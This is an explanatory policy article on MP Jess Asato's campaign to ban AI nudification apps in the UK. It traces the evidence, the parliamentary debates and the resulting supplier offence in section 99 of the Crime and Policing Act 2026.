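# Jess Asato's campaign to ban AI nudification apps in the UK

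## What are nudification apps, and why were they still legal in 2024?

Nudification apps are programs and websites that use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn a photograph of a real, clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft in Suffolk, began calling for a UK ban on them in November 2024. British law already punished some uses of these apps, especially making sexual images of children, but it was not an offence to build, sell or advertise them. Parliament has since made this an offence under section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which took effect on 29 June 2026.

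Asato was elected to the House of Commons on 4 July 2024 with a majority of 2,016, according to UK Parliament's *Jess Asato Elections won*. Before that she was head of policy and public affairs at the children's charity Barnardo's and worked for the domestic abuse charity SafeLives, according to the author's note to her Progress article, *To Deliver on Targets of Halving VAWG in a Decade*. She also worked on the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires online services to deal with illegal content and content harmful to children. She takes some credit for the Act's stronger age checks on pornography in a debate transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025).

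### How the tools work, and on whom

Nudification apps take no skill to use. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how a user uploads a picture of someone, perhaps from a school yearbook or a social media post, and gets an "undressed" version within minutes. The website uses an image model, trained on a large stock of pictures to learn what bodies look like, to fill in a plausible body where the clothes were. The result shows a real person's face on an invented body, and someone who comes across it may have no way of telling that the body is fake.

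Ding and colleagues start their history in December 2017, when Reddit users put the faces of women celebrities into nude pictures with a face-swapping program. Those early programs required technical expertise and gave uneven results. The larger image models of the 2020s removed both obstacles, and because developers had released some of them for anyone to download and retrain, people produced tens of thousands of variants for making sexual images, mostly of women. Businesses then built simple websites and apps on the technology and charged for their use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, cites an audit of 20 such paid sites and concludes that the barrier to making these images is now "remarkably low".

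In August 2024, researchers at Internet Matters, a British not-for-profit that works on children's online safety, found nudification sites in the ordinary results of leading search engines. *The new face of digital abuse* (2024) reports that some sites offered unlimited images for $9.99 a month, and that the sites did not check users' ages. It also reports that 24 million people visited a sample of 34 sites "in September 2024 alone". The year appears to be a mistake for 2023, since the reference is to a 2023 report by the research company Graphika.

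Nudification apps are used mainly on images of women and girls, partly because of what users want and partly because of the training data. Ding and colleagues report that an early study of one undressing app from 2019 found it could not produce images of men, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. In 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, wrote that many later tools also work only on female images because their makers trained them that way.

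### What the law covered, step by step

Children had the oldest and widest protection. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make, show or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child (Home Office, 2025). A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph but isn't one, so the term fits deepfakes. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 added possession, according to a timeline in *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* by the law firm Olliers. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also makes it an offence to possess "prohibited images" of children, but this covers cartoons and computer graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) warns prosecutors not to charge this offence by mistake in pseudo-photograph cases. A teenager who nudified a classmate in 2024 was therefore committing an offence under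 laws that long predated the app.

The law on intimate images of adults changed in stages. Until 2024 the main offence was the "revenge porn" law of 2015, which covered disclosing a private sexual photograph or film and, as the barristers' chambers 5KBW explain, required proof that the sharer intended to cause distress. Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* replaced it in England and Wales from 31 January 2024 by adding section 66B to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It is now an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. The words "or appears to show" extend the offence to fakes. Prosecutors no longer need to prove a motive for the basic offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison where the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation,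 or acted for sexual gratification, or where someone threatened to share the picture.

Ministers made this a priority offence in November 2024, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Online services must actively guard against priority offences, but they may wait for a report before acting on other illegal content.

Throughout 2024, a person who made a fake nude of an adult colleague committed no intimate-image offence unless they shared it or threatened to. The Conservative government had announced an offence of creating such images, but the bill ran out of time before the election. Labour promised one in its manifesto but, as Internet Matters pointed out, left it out of the King's Speech that July. In a November 2024 speech, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety* (2024), Asato described creating nude deepfakes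 of non-consenting adults as already illegal, though it did not become illegal until more than 14 months later.

The change came through section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which put two offences into the Sexual Offences Act 2003:

- Section 66E covers intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. That is the statute's term for an image that appears to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but is not, or not only, a real one.
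- Section 66F covers asking for such an image. The person asking commits the offence even if nobody ever makes the picture, and wherever in the world the person they asked happens to be.

Both offences carry a fine or a short prison sentence and allow a defence of "reasonable excuse". The government must review that defence within two years. The offences came into force on 6 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed on 15 January.

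All of these offences concern making, possessing, sharing or requesting an image. None makes it a crime to write the software, host it or sell subscriptions to it. A prosecutor could perhaps have stretched them a little, because a site that generates a picture on its own servers might seem to "create" it. Ding and colleagues criticise several American state laws for not saying who in the AI supply chain counts as the creator. Section 66E, however, requires an intentional act directed at an image of a particular person, which fits the customer who picks the photograph far better than the company whose machine processes it automatically. The sharing offence expressly exempts providers of internet services through which somebody else shares a picture.

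Prosecutors could still use the ordinary rules on helping another person commit a crime, and the 2025 Act mentions aiding and abetting a creation offence. Such a case must link the supplier to an unlawful image that a user made, but creating fake nudes of adults did not become an offence until February 2026. For the requesting offence, Parliament ruled out liability under sections 45 and 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 for encouraging or assisting a request.

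Ministers' answers in Parliament show the same gap in the law. In November 2024 the Bishop of St Albans asked what plans the government had to ban apps that create deepfake nudes. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch described the offences on images and the duties of online services but did not mention the apps, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about regulation of new technologies* (2024). By May 2025 the government had put an offence aimed at tools before Parliament, but it covered only AI tools "designed to generate child sexual abuse material", according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025). It did not cover a developer who advertised a product for undressing adults, regardless of how teenagers used it.

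Scotland, which has its own criminal law, was further behind. In its consultation *Protections in the justice system for women and girls*, which closed on 31 August 2026, the Scottish Government was still seeking views on a creation offence and on what to do about nudify apps.

### The evidence behind the case for a ban

Much of the early argument relied on a single survey, carried out for Internet Matters in June 2024. The polling company Opinium questioned 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17, a sample meant to represent the whole UK. The published results on nude deepfakes cover only 13- to 17-year-olds, so those percentages are based on fewer than 1,000 people. Internet Matters was itself campaigning, and its October 2024 report on the results called for a ban.

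Its best-known finding is that 13% of teenagers had some experience of a nude deepfake. About 6% had come across one online, 5% had used a "declothing" app or knew someone who had, and 2% had sent or received one. None of these categories counts victims specifically, which helps explain why boys (18%) reported experience twice as often as girls (9%), even though girls are the usual targets. Internet Matters then scaled the 13% up to the UK's teenage population and got 529,632, which campaigners rounded to half a million children. The unrounded figure is too precise, since a change of one percentage point moves it by about 40,000. More importantly, the half million includes teenagers who once saw a fake picture of a celebrity or only heard that a classmate had used an app.

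Opinium also asked teenagers whether having a nude deepfake of them made and shared would be worse than having a real nude shared. About 55% agreed, 12% disagreed and 33% were unsure, and girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly (38% against 27%). The comments explain why many thought a deepfake would be worse. A teenager who took a real picture at least knows that it exists, while the victim of a deepfake had no choice at any stage and may never learn who made it, and friends or parents may believe it is real. One 14-year-old boy said it would make him feel "like I had a stalker".

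In the poll, 84% of teenagers and 80% of parents agreed that "declothing apps and websites should be banned for everyone". Almost the same shares (81% and 82%) agreed with a separate statement that the tools should be restricted to people aged 18 and over, so many people must have agreed with both. Some will have meant the age limit as a minimum, and some were probably agreeing with anything that sounded tough on these apps. The poll is good evidence that families wanted action, but weaker evidence that they had weighed a total ban against an age limit and chosen the ban.

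The other widely repeated figure is that 99% of nude deepfakes show women and girls. Internet Matters, Asato and the Children's Commissioner all used it, and Internet Matters and Asato's Progress article both credit *State of Deepfakes*, a non-academic report published in 2023 by a company called Security Hero. Euronews (2023) described its makers as analysts for a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. They looked at 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites, and concluded that 98% of the videos were pornographic and that 99% of the people in the pornographic ones were women. The Northern Irish fact-checker FactCheckNI compared this with a 2019 study by the detection company Deeptrace, now Sensity, which used a similar method on 14,678 videos and found only women in the pornographic ones.

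The evidence supports the 99% figure as a description of who appears in published deepfake pornography, but people usually use it to make a broader claim. It is not a measured share of everyone whose picture has gone through a nudification app. Both companies counted videos on public websites, where nearly all the targets in 2019 were entertainers. A nudification app typically produces a still picture of someone the user knows, and that picture may never leave a group chat. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, found that 2.2% said they had been victims, and that men reported it more often than women. Self-reports are also limited, especially because many victims never find out.

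Better data on children came later from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. With Childline, it runs Report Remove, a confidential service through which under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves. Between January and September 2025, the service received 846 reports that analysts confirmed as child sexual abuse imagery, and in 161 of them (19%) the young person said that some or all of the material was fake or altered, according to the IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025). Unlike the 13%, this figure counts actual victims. But it includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and children can only report pictures they know about, so the 161 cases do not measure how many children the apps had harmed. The IWF also found that girls appeared in 98% of the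 AI-generated abuse images and videos it confirmed in 2024 for which analysts recorded the child's sex. That is close to Security Hero's figure, but it comes from a different kind of material and a more careful count.

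## How did Asato make the case for a ban, and how did ministers respond?

In speeches and articles from November 2024 onward, Asato argued that it made little sense to punish people for making fake nudes while leaving companies free to sell them the software. Ministers answered questions about the apps by listing offences that covered the images, and from May 2025 they added that they were also looking at the tools.

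### When the campaign began

Peers had raised the apps in Parliament before Asato became an MP. In February 2024 they questioned the Conservative government about people using AI to make intimate images without consent, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2024). One peer said that use of "nudify apps" had grown hugely since the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, doubted how much harm making such images did. Peers also asked whether developers should have to show what they were doing to prevent deepfakes. The minister replied that an outright ban on creating any deepfake material "presents a number of challenges", and pointed to the offences of sharing intimate images (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Such a ban would be much broader than one on nudification apps.

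Internet Matters called for a ban on the apps in October 2024, and Asato followed within weeks. Her earliest dated statement appears to be a speech on 26 November 2024 in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate subjects without voting. She said that "last week I called on the Government to ban nudifying tools and apps", according to Parallel Parliament. She did not make that earlier call at science questions on 20 November or at business questions the next day.

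It may have been her undated article for Progress, in which she makes the same case in similar words. She wrote there that the Online Safety Act had outlawed sharing adult deepfakes "earlier this year", meaning 2024, and she used Internet Matters' polling, so the article probably dates from the last three months of that year.

On 13 January 2026, *Lowestoft MP says AI-generated images left her feeling “powerless”* (Oak, 2026) reported that Asato had been campaigning for a ban for "over a year and a half". That would mean she started by mid-July 2024, within days of her election and before her maiden speech on 26 July. Her dated public statements begin in November 2024, about 14 months before the report. According to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Asato*, none of the written questions she tabled from October 2024 to late January 2025 concerned nudification, although several were about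 sexual exploitation in Lowestoft. She may have raised the apps privately before November 2024.

### The zombie-knife argument

Asato mainly compared the apps to zombie knives, large blades designed to look threatening. "We would not ban the possession of zombie knives without banning their sale", she said in the November debate. She argued that since the law already punished people who made or shared fake nudes of children, it should also stop the trade in the programs that produced them.

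The comparison is inexact because a shop that sells a zombie knife sells the illegal object itself, whereas a nudification company sells software that its customer uses to make the illegal picture. The law often punishes a harmful act but leaves the tool on sale, as it does with kitchen knives. The zombie-knife argument therefore works only if nudification apps, like zombie knives, have little ordinary use.

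In *Nudification apps facilitate digital sexual assault*, a July 2025 article in LabourList, Asato wrote that "there is no justification for the existence of these apps" and described them as a tool for digital sexual assault. She contrasted them with AI that might help to cure cancer or speed up health appointments, so that readers would not think she opposed AI in general.

Asato was very nearly right about apps that do nothing except undress people in photographs. An adult can lawfully make a fake nude of themselves, or of a partner who agrees, because the creation offence applies only where there is no consent. But a website that receives a photograph cannot easily tell whether the person in it agreed. A ban would take a minor amusement away from some consenting adults, but it is hard to see how a supplier could serve them without also serving people who had no consent.

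Asato's other main argument was about children as offenders. In November 2024 she said that Britain seemed to be setting children up "to fail, to be harmed and to be criminalised". By July 2025 she was writing about social media adverts that encouraged young people to download the apps. A teenager who used one to nudify a classmate could be prosecuted, while the business that took the payment might not be. This is probably her strongest point, because the business knows what its product does and makes money from it, while the teenager may not know that the result counts as child abuse imagery.

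This argument supports keeping the apps away from children more than it supports an outright ban, and a ban on suppliers does not remove the teenager's own liability. An age limit would address much of the concern if sites enforced it. Asato wanted to go further than an age limit because adult women are targets too. Writing in Progress, she urged ministers to listen to the teenagers and parents who had told pollsters that the tools should be illegal for everyone, and she linked the ban to Labour's target of halving violence against women and girls within a decade.

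Another reason for acting against suppliers is that prosecuting people for individual images puts much of the work on victims. PoliticsHome (2025) reported that a woman called Jodie discovered that a man she trusted had posted deepfakes of her with abusive captions and details of where she was. Officers at the first police station she visited decided there was no crime, and officers at a second told her that the captions were criminal but the deepfakes were not. The man had targeted 14 other women. Jodie's case does not show how he made the pictures, so it is not direct evidence about nudification apps. But it shows how much a victim may have to do before the police act against one offender, whereas a case against a supplier could affect all its customers at once.

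Asato's statistics were weaker than her reasoning. She cited a 400% rise in three statements, but described a different rise each time. In Progress, it was in deepfake sexual content online since 2017. In a February 2025 speech, according to Parallel Parliament, it was in deepfake cases at the Revenge Porn Helpline. In LabourList, it was in nude deepfakes during the first half of 2025. These may be three separate statistics with matching values, but she said who had done the counting only in the speech.

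### Objections to a ban

The hardest problem is that the same software can have both harmless and harmful uses. The law firm Lewis Silkin pointed out in *Children's Commissioner for England calls for more legislation* (2025) that people can also make nude deepfakes with more benign apps, such as those that let them "try on" different clothes on an avatar. Banning every program that can produce a fake nude would catch ordinary photo editors and many image generators, but suppliers could get around a ban limited to programs advertised as nudifiers by renaming them.

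In her speeches and articles of 2024 and 2025, Asato called for a ban on "nudifying tools and apps" without defining them. De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, proposed covering tools designed or marketed for nudification, according to Lewis Silkin. Because the proposal includes the word "designed", a court could consider how a developer built and trained a product as well as how it was advertised. The ban would not cover clothes-fitting apps, or general-purpose image generators whose developers never intended them to undress anyone but did little to prevent it.

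Many suppliers could also be abroad, and British courts would have little power to punish a company with no staff or property in Britain. In June 2026 Asato called for the law to apply outside the UK, according to Hello Rayo's *Lowestoft MP speaks alongside other women on deepfake images*. That would let prosecutors charge a foreign supplier, but they would still need another country's help to bring anyone to trial.

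Pressure on the companies that help suppliers find customers may achieve more. Meadows (2024) reported in *Parents and children say*, an article for Internet Matters, that people could find nudifying tools through app stores as well as search engines. Many of the companies that run these services do business in Britain, and a ban would give them a clear reason to remove the tools. Asato complained in a debate on 26 February 2025, about how the regulator Ofcom was implementing the Online Safety Act, that the Act had left out app stores and that Ofcom had two years to review them. She wanted age checks in app stores to protect children from harmful apps in general, but did not connect this to enforcing a nudification ban.

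A new offence cannot remove software already on people's computers, and some of that software works without a supplier. This includes freely downloadable image models, and PoliticsHome reported that some deepfake makers had also built desktop programs that made the images quick and easy to produce.

A ban could still reduce casual use. Asato complained that the tools were cheap and easy to find, and a 14-year-old who taps on an advert is unlikely to set up an image model at home if the advert disappears. The desktop programs weaken this argument because they also take little skill, so a ban would have to cover people who distribute them as well as companies that run paid websites. Asato did not estimate how many users a ban would stop, and no one could work that out from the polling she relied on.

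### The Children's Commissioner's report

De Souza also called for a ban on 28 April 2025, when she published the Children's Commissioner's report *One day this could happen to me* (2025), which drew on what children had told her about nudification. Some feared that "a stranger, a classmate, or even a friend" might use the technology on them, according to the BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children*. Girls said they avoided posting pictures or taking part online so that nobody would have material to use. De Souza compared this with the rules girls follow offline, "like not walking home alone at night".

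This added to the case a harm that Internet Matters' poll had not measured. A girl who stops posting pictures because she fears nudification has lost something even if nobody makes a fake nude of her, and no count of images or victims would include her. Children's accounts are good evidence of how that fear changes behaviour, but they are less useful for showing how many girls have withdrawn from online life, or how far nudification is responsible when girls also face other harassment online.

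De Souza made four recommendations to the government:

- It should ban nudification apps completely.
- It should make developers of generative AI tools identify the risks their products pose to children and act to reduce them.
- It should set up a system for removing sexually explicit deepfakes of children from the internet.
- It should recognise deepfake sexual abuse as a form of violence against women and girls.

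The duty on developers went beyond what Asato was asking for at the time. It could apply to general-purpose image generators, which a ban on dedicated nudification apps would not cover.

De Souza, whose office speaks for children, framed her call around them. In *Children's Commissioner calls for immediate ban of AI apps* (2025), the press notice for the report, she called for a total ban on apps that generate sexually explicit deepfakes "of children". Read literally, that would not cover apps that undress adults. But when the government pointed to its planned offence for AI tools that generate child abuse images, her spokesman told the BBC that there should be no nudifying apps at all, "not just no apps that are classed as child sexual abuse generators".

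In practice, de Souza and Asato wanted the same apps banned. Asato had spoken five months before de Souza and had included adult victims from the start, and Internet Matters had called for a ban before either of them. Asato's connection to Internet Matters is well documented. She used its figures, and Meadows quoted her two days after the Westminster Hall debate. There is no similar evidence that she and de Souza worked together. The press notice and the BBC's report do not mention Asato, and Asato did not mention de Souza in her LabourList article that July.

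### What Asato's amendments covered

In June 2025 Asato had an opportunity to propose a ban as legislation. The Crime and Policing Bill had reached its report stage, when MPs can put forward changes to a bill in the full Commons. She tabled four new clauses and spoke in support of them on 18 June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. They followed a review of online pornography that the Conservative peer Baroness Bertin had carried out for the government, and all four were about pornography:

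- New clause 102 would have banned pornography that depicts strangulation. Asato said that existing law required its removal only where the act was clearly life-threatening.
- New clause 103 would have applied the limits on offline pornography to websites. Her examples were videos of adult performers made to look like children and videos about sex between step-relatives.
- New clause 104 would have extended the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to sites that host only commercially produced pornography.
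- New clause 105 would have required sites to check the age and consent of everyone shown, and to let performers withdraw their consent later.

None of these would have outlawed nudification tools, and Asato did not mention the tools in her speech that day. New clause 105 came closest. It would have required pornography sites to confirm the consent of every woman in their videos, which would have made it hard to justify hosting deepfakes of women who had never agreed to appear. But the clause applied to the sites that showed the material, so a company selling nudification software could have carried on as before.

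The distinction matters because Asato thanked ministers for "accepting the principle" of some of her amendments when the bill returned from the House of Lords on 14 April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. She had first tabled these amendments the year before, and Baroness Bertin had since taken them up. Asato said ministers had agreed to make it an offence to possess or publish pornography showing strangulation or suffocation, which built on her new clause 102, and to ban pornography that features step-incest or performers playing children.

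The last change she listed gave ministers a power to make sites verify performers' age and consent and let performers withdraw that consent. Her new clause 105 would have imposed the duty directly, so she urged the government to keep to its timetable for using the power. She did not list new clause 104 among the successes or present the ban on nudification tools as one of her amendments. She had campaigned for that ban through speeches and articles.

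### How ministers' answers changed

When Asato began calling for a ban, the government was still looking for a bill in which to make creating deepfakes an offence, as its manifesto had promised. Becky Gittins, the Labour MP for Clwyd East, asked about intimate image abuse online, and the technology minister Feryal Clark replied on 20 November 2024 that officials were trying to "identify the most appropriate legislative vehicle" for the offence (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

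In January 2025 another MP asked the technology department what it was doing to prevent the use of "denudifying apps". The reply covered the planned offence of creating sexual deepfakes, the existing offence of sharing them and online platforms' duties, according to Parallel Parliament. It did not mention any action against the apps. On 27 February, the day after Asato's speech on the Online Safety Act, Clark was asked how the department was protecting women and girls from deepfake pornography. Clark gave a similar answer, pointing to platforms' duty to remove illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament.

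That same month the government announced its offence for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Ministers had now accepted that the law could punish people for making or distributing software, as well as for what they did with it, which weakened any objection in principle to Asato's proposal. Defining the software remained a practical problem, and it is harder for nudification apps because their sellers can say they built them for pictures of adults.

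On 13 May 2025, the technology department answered a peer who had asked for the government's response to de Souza's recommendation of a ban. The department repeated its list of image offences but added that the government was "actively looking at options to address ‘nudification’ tools themselves", according to Parallel Parliament. It had said nothing like this four months earlier when answering a question about the same kind of app, so this looks like a real change of position. The answer came 15 days after de Souza published her report, which may well have prompted the change, although ministers could have been working on the subject already.

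Six months later, ministers were still considering a ban. On 5 November 2025 Jess Phillips, the Home Office minister responsible for tackling violence against women and girls, told an MP that the government was "actively considering what action is needed" on a prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament. She wanted to be sure any measure would be effective, and promised an update "in due course". Asked two days later about removing the apps from app stores, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was "looking into this closely", according to Parallel Parliament.

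Neither minister had ruled out a ban or committed to one. Asato had called a ban "imperative" in Progress, but she was more cautious in LabourList that July, where she only hoped that the government would "look at" one. The government had already said it was doing so.

On 16 December 2025 an MP asked in the Commons how the justice system was protecting victims of online misogyny. Westminster Brief's *Online Misogyny* (2025) reports that the justice minister, Alex Davies-Jones, cited the offence of creating intimate deepfakes and the planned offence of taking intimate images without consent, and promised in general terms to "go further". Two days later, the government published its violence against women and girls strategy, which promised to ban nudification tools.

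## What did the government promise, and what does the law ban?

In the strategy's action plan, *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (Home Office, 2025), the government promised to "ban nudification apps and other tools designed to create synthetic non-consensual intimate images" and to target the companies and individuals who supply them. In the main strategy document, it supported this with a count of more than 290 such tools in 2025.

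The next item in the action plan was a softer pledge about children's phones. Ministers wanted to make it "impossible" for a child to take, share or view a nude image, but they promised no law and said only that they were "working constructively with companies". Figueiredo (2025), in *UK strategy avoids urging tech firms to add device-level nudity-blocking tools*, pointed out on the same day that this did not require anything of phone makers. On 9 September 2026 the government said it would legislate, according to DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026).

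The two pledges deal with different problems. A filter on a girl's phone might stop her from taking or receiving a nude picture, but it would not stop a classmate from putting an ordinary photograph of her through a nudification app on his own computer.

### Reactions to the promise

De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, said she was "delighted" by the ban and had pushed for it. She worried that too much of the strategy would protect only girls aged 16 or over, and she wanted the government to make companies put nudity-detecting software on every device a child owns. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the IWF, also wanted compulsory protections on devices, and said that nudification apps "have no reason to exist as a product". The IWF described the ban as the result of its own campaign, and neither its response nor de Souza's mentioned Asato.

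In the press notice for the strategy, *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, UK ministers wrongly described the IWF's 19% figure as images manipulated "using AI". The figure covers fake or altered material, including images changed with ordinary photo editing.

The most critical response came from SWGfL, the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports adult victims. SWGfL's *Violence Against Women and Girls Strategy* supported a ban but complained that the government had been much clearer about protecting children than adult women. SWGfL counted ten mentions of children for every mention of adults in the government's strategy, and seven for every one in the action plan. Word counts are weak evidence of who a law will protect, and the promised ban was never limited to images of children. The complaint fits the phone pledge better, since that pledge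 offered adults nothing.

SWGfL also asked whether the ban would cover open-source tools, overseas suppliers and new AI models. In *Revenge Porn Helpline Warns About the Continued Threat of Nudification Apps*, its helpline feared that the ban would apply only to tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. A supplier could then avoid the ban by adding a few other features. In *Government VAWG Strategy*, the charity Glitch wanted the ban to cover the places where people find the apps, including social media searches and app stores. Nobody could answer these questions until ministers published a draft.

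### From promise to law

The government chose the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Baroness Bertin, whose pornography review informed Asato's June 2025 amendments, spoke at the bill's committee stage on 9 December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Bertin debates involving the Ministry of Justice during the 2024 Parliament*. Her own nudification amendment, aimed at users, would have made it an offence for an adult to possess software whose "primary purpose" is making intimate images of another person, or to possess any software intending to make them, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Fifth Marshalled List of Amendments*. Anyone with a reasonable excuse would have had a defence.

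Ministers announced a clause aimed at suppliers on 23 February 2026. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson and the justice minister Baroness Levitt described it as a response to Bertin's amendment and a way to keep the promise made in the strategy (Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Peers added the clause to the bill on 2 March.

Bertin still wanted a possession offence and put it to a vote that day, according to Parallel Parliament. Peers approved it, Solicitor News reported. Levitt had argued against it, saying that people who made or shared images without consent were already committing offences. She also said many users open a nudification tool on a website and never possess it, so the law would treat nearly identical tools differently depending on whether someone had downloaded them (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

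Levitt was right about the mismatch, but it is not a strong reason to leave downloaded tools alone, because they are the tools a ban on suppliers is least able to control. Her point about existing offences is better, though relying on those offences means the police can do little about someone who has such a tool until there is an image.

Bertin eventually accepted the government's approach. On 16 April Levitt asked the Lords to drop the possession offence, saying it would not "make a meaningful difference", according to Parallel Parliament. The offence does not appear in the UK government's overarching factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April, and the ban on suppliers took effect two months later.

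### How the section 99 offence works

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under these sections, a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers a website that runs the software without giving customers a copy. The wording also seems to cover the data file that contains a trained AI model. A generator can either create the images or help to create them, as with an add-on that enables an ordinary image model to undress people.

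Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier made or supplied the product for that use. They do not have to prove what the supplier privately intended. A court could look at how the supplier advertised the product, what it trained the product on and how customers used it. Forbidding misuse in the terms of service would not be enough on its own to rule out an offence.

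Levitt told peers that the offence applies whether or not making intimate images is a tool's "primary purpose", according to Parallel Parliament. This addresses the helpline's concern about tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. But the offence does not cover a product merely because somebody could misuse it, as they could an ordinary photo editor. The government's factsheet describes the offence as covering a tool that "can generate" these images, which is looser than the Act's phrase, "for use as a generator".

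The government promised to ban tools for making non-consensual intimate images, but the ban in the Act does not depend on consent. The December press notice described fake nudes of people made "without their permission", and on 30 January 2026 the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still describing a ban on tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images", according to Parallel Parliament. In their February letter, Hanson and Levitt said the offence would cover all intimate image generators, whether or not people used them with consent. The Act takes the same approach, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone used the tool without consent, or that the supplier built it for such use.

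Consent matters only to the supplier's defence. A supplier is not guilty if it proves, normally on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make images without consent. In theory, a service for consenting adults could use this defence if it could reliably check their consent.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months in prison must also register as a sex offender. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty, but carelessness alone is not enough.

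People have a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Members of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have a defence for their agencies' work, as do Ofcom's staff and people helping it for its online safety work. Internet companies do not commit the offence just by carrying other people's data. A company that stores a generator for a user also does not commit the offence if it did not know what it was storing and promptly removes the generator or blocks access to it after finding out.

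### Five cases

The law most clearly covers a developer in England who sells an app advertised as able to undress people in photographs. The developer has made, offered and supplied a generator, and the prosecution does not need to find a victim or show that any customer produced a picture. Finishing the app before 29 June 2026 would help only against the charge of making it, because every later sale is a new act of supply. The developer could technically raise the defence but would find it very hard to prove.

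The law is much less clear for a company whose general-purpose image generator has filters against nudity. Section 99 does not exempt general-purpose systems, and ministers listed AI models among the tools the offence would cover. The company would argue first that it did not supply its product for use as a generator of intimate images. The Act does not specify how much sexual use, or how much knowledge of that use, would defeat this argument, so a court will have to decide.

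If the court rejected the argument, the company would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, which is a demanding standard. A company that blocked obvious requests but ignored reports of an easy way around its filters would probably fail. The courts would also have to decide how much testing and monitoring a careful company must do.

Open-source models make this harder, because users can remove a model's filters after downloading it. The Act does not settle whether a developer who releases such a model has taken all reasonable steps. It is clearer that someone who retrains the model to undress people has adapted it, and that someone who then offers that version to others, even for free, has offered to supply it.

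An app store that learns it is hosting a nudification app must remove it promptly to keep its protection. The Act does not define "promptly", and a complaint from a member of the public may not be enough to show that the store knew what the app was. The protection applies to storing information for a user, but an app store may also review the app, recommend it and take a share of the price. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to supplying it. The prosecutor would still have to meet the reasonable-person test, and the store could try to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps.

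The fourth case is a foreign website that people in Britain use. Prosecutors can charge UK nationals, UK companies and other UK associations for what they do overseas, so a British developer who moved to Spain could still be charged. This rule does not cover a foreign company run by foreigners. A prosecutor might argue that such a company supplies its service in England whenever a customer there uses it, but section 99 does not address this. When Bertin raised foreign apps on 2 March, Levitt replied that criminal offences typically apply only where prosecutors can establish UK jurisdiction, and that regulation has "a much wider reach", according to Parallel Parliament.

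The regulation she meant is the Online Safety Act. Levitt explained on 16 April that social media companies must take down content that supplies nudification tools, and search engines must make results that lead to the tools less visible (Parallel Parliament). She did not include app stores, which Glitch had wanted the ban to cover.

A pupil who only uses a nudification app does not commit the section 99 offence, although the separate offences of making the images still apply. Sending classmates a copy of the program may make the pupil a supplier, but it is less clear whether sending a link would.

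### Where in the UK the ban applies

Section 99 applies in England and Wales, according to Hanson and Levitt, so it does not fill the gap in Scotland. The rule about acts overseas covers a British developer in Spain but not a developer in Glasgow, because Scotland is not overseas. If the Glasgow developer has customers in England, prosecutors might be able to argue that the supply took place there.

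### The offence for child abuse image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates a separate offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, under section 72 for England and Wales and under other sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland. It is wider than the section 99 offence in one respect, because it covers possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying one. The maximum sentence is five years.

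Ministers therefore accepted a possession offence here while opposing Bertin's. Offenders take ordinary AI models, train them on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to each other, according to the UK government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). People keep these models as files, whereas many users of nudification apps only visit a website, which makes the difference in treatment easier to defend.

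Section 72 also applies to a narrow group of people. The government says it targets those who optimise models for abuse images and "will not criminalise AI developers". The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron complained in March that the government had deliberately narrowed her original proposal to cover only files created "deliberately and exclusively" for this purpose, according to Parallel Parliament. She proposed an amendment to make online services assess the risk that people would use them to make child abuse images, but peers rejected it by 145 votes to 121.

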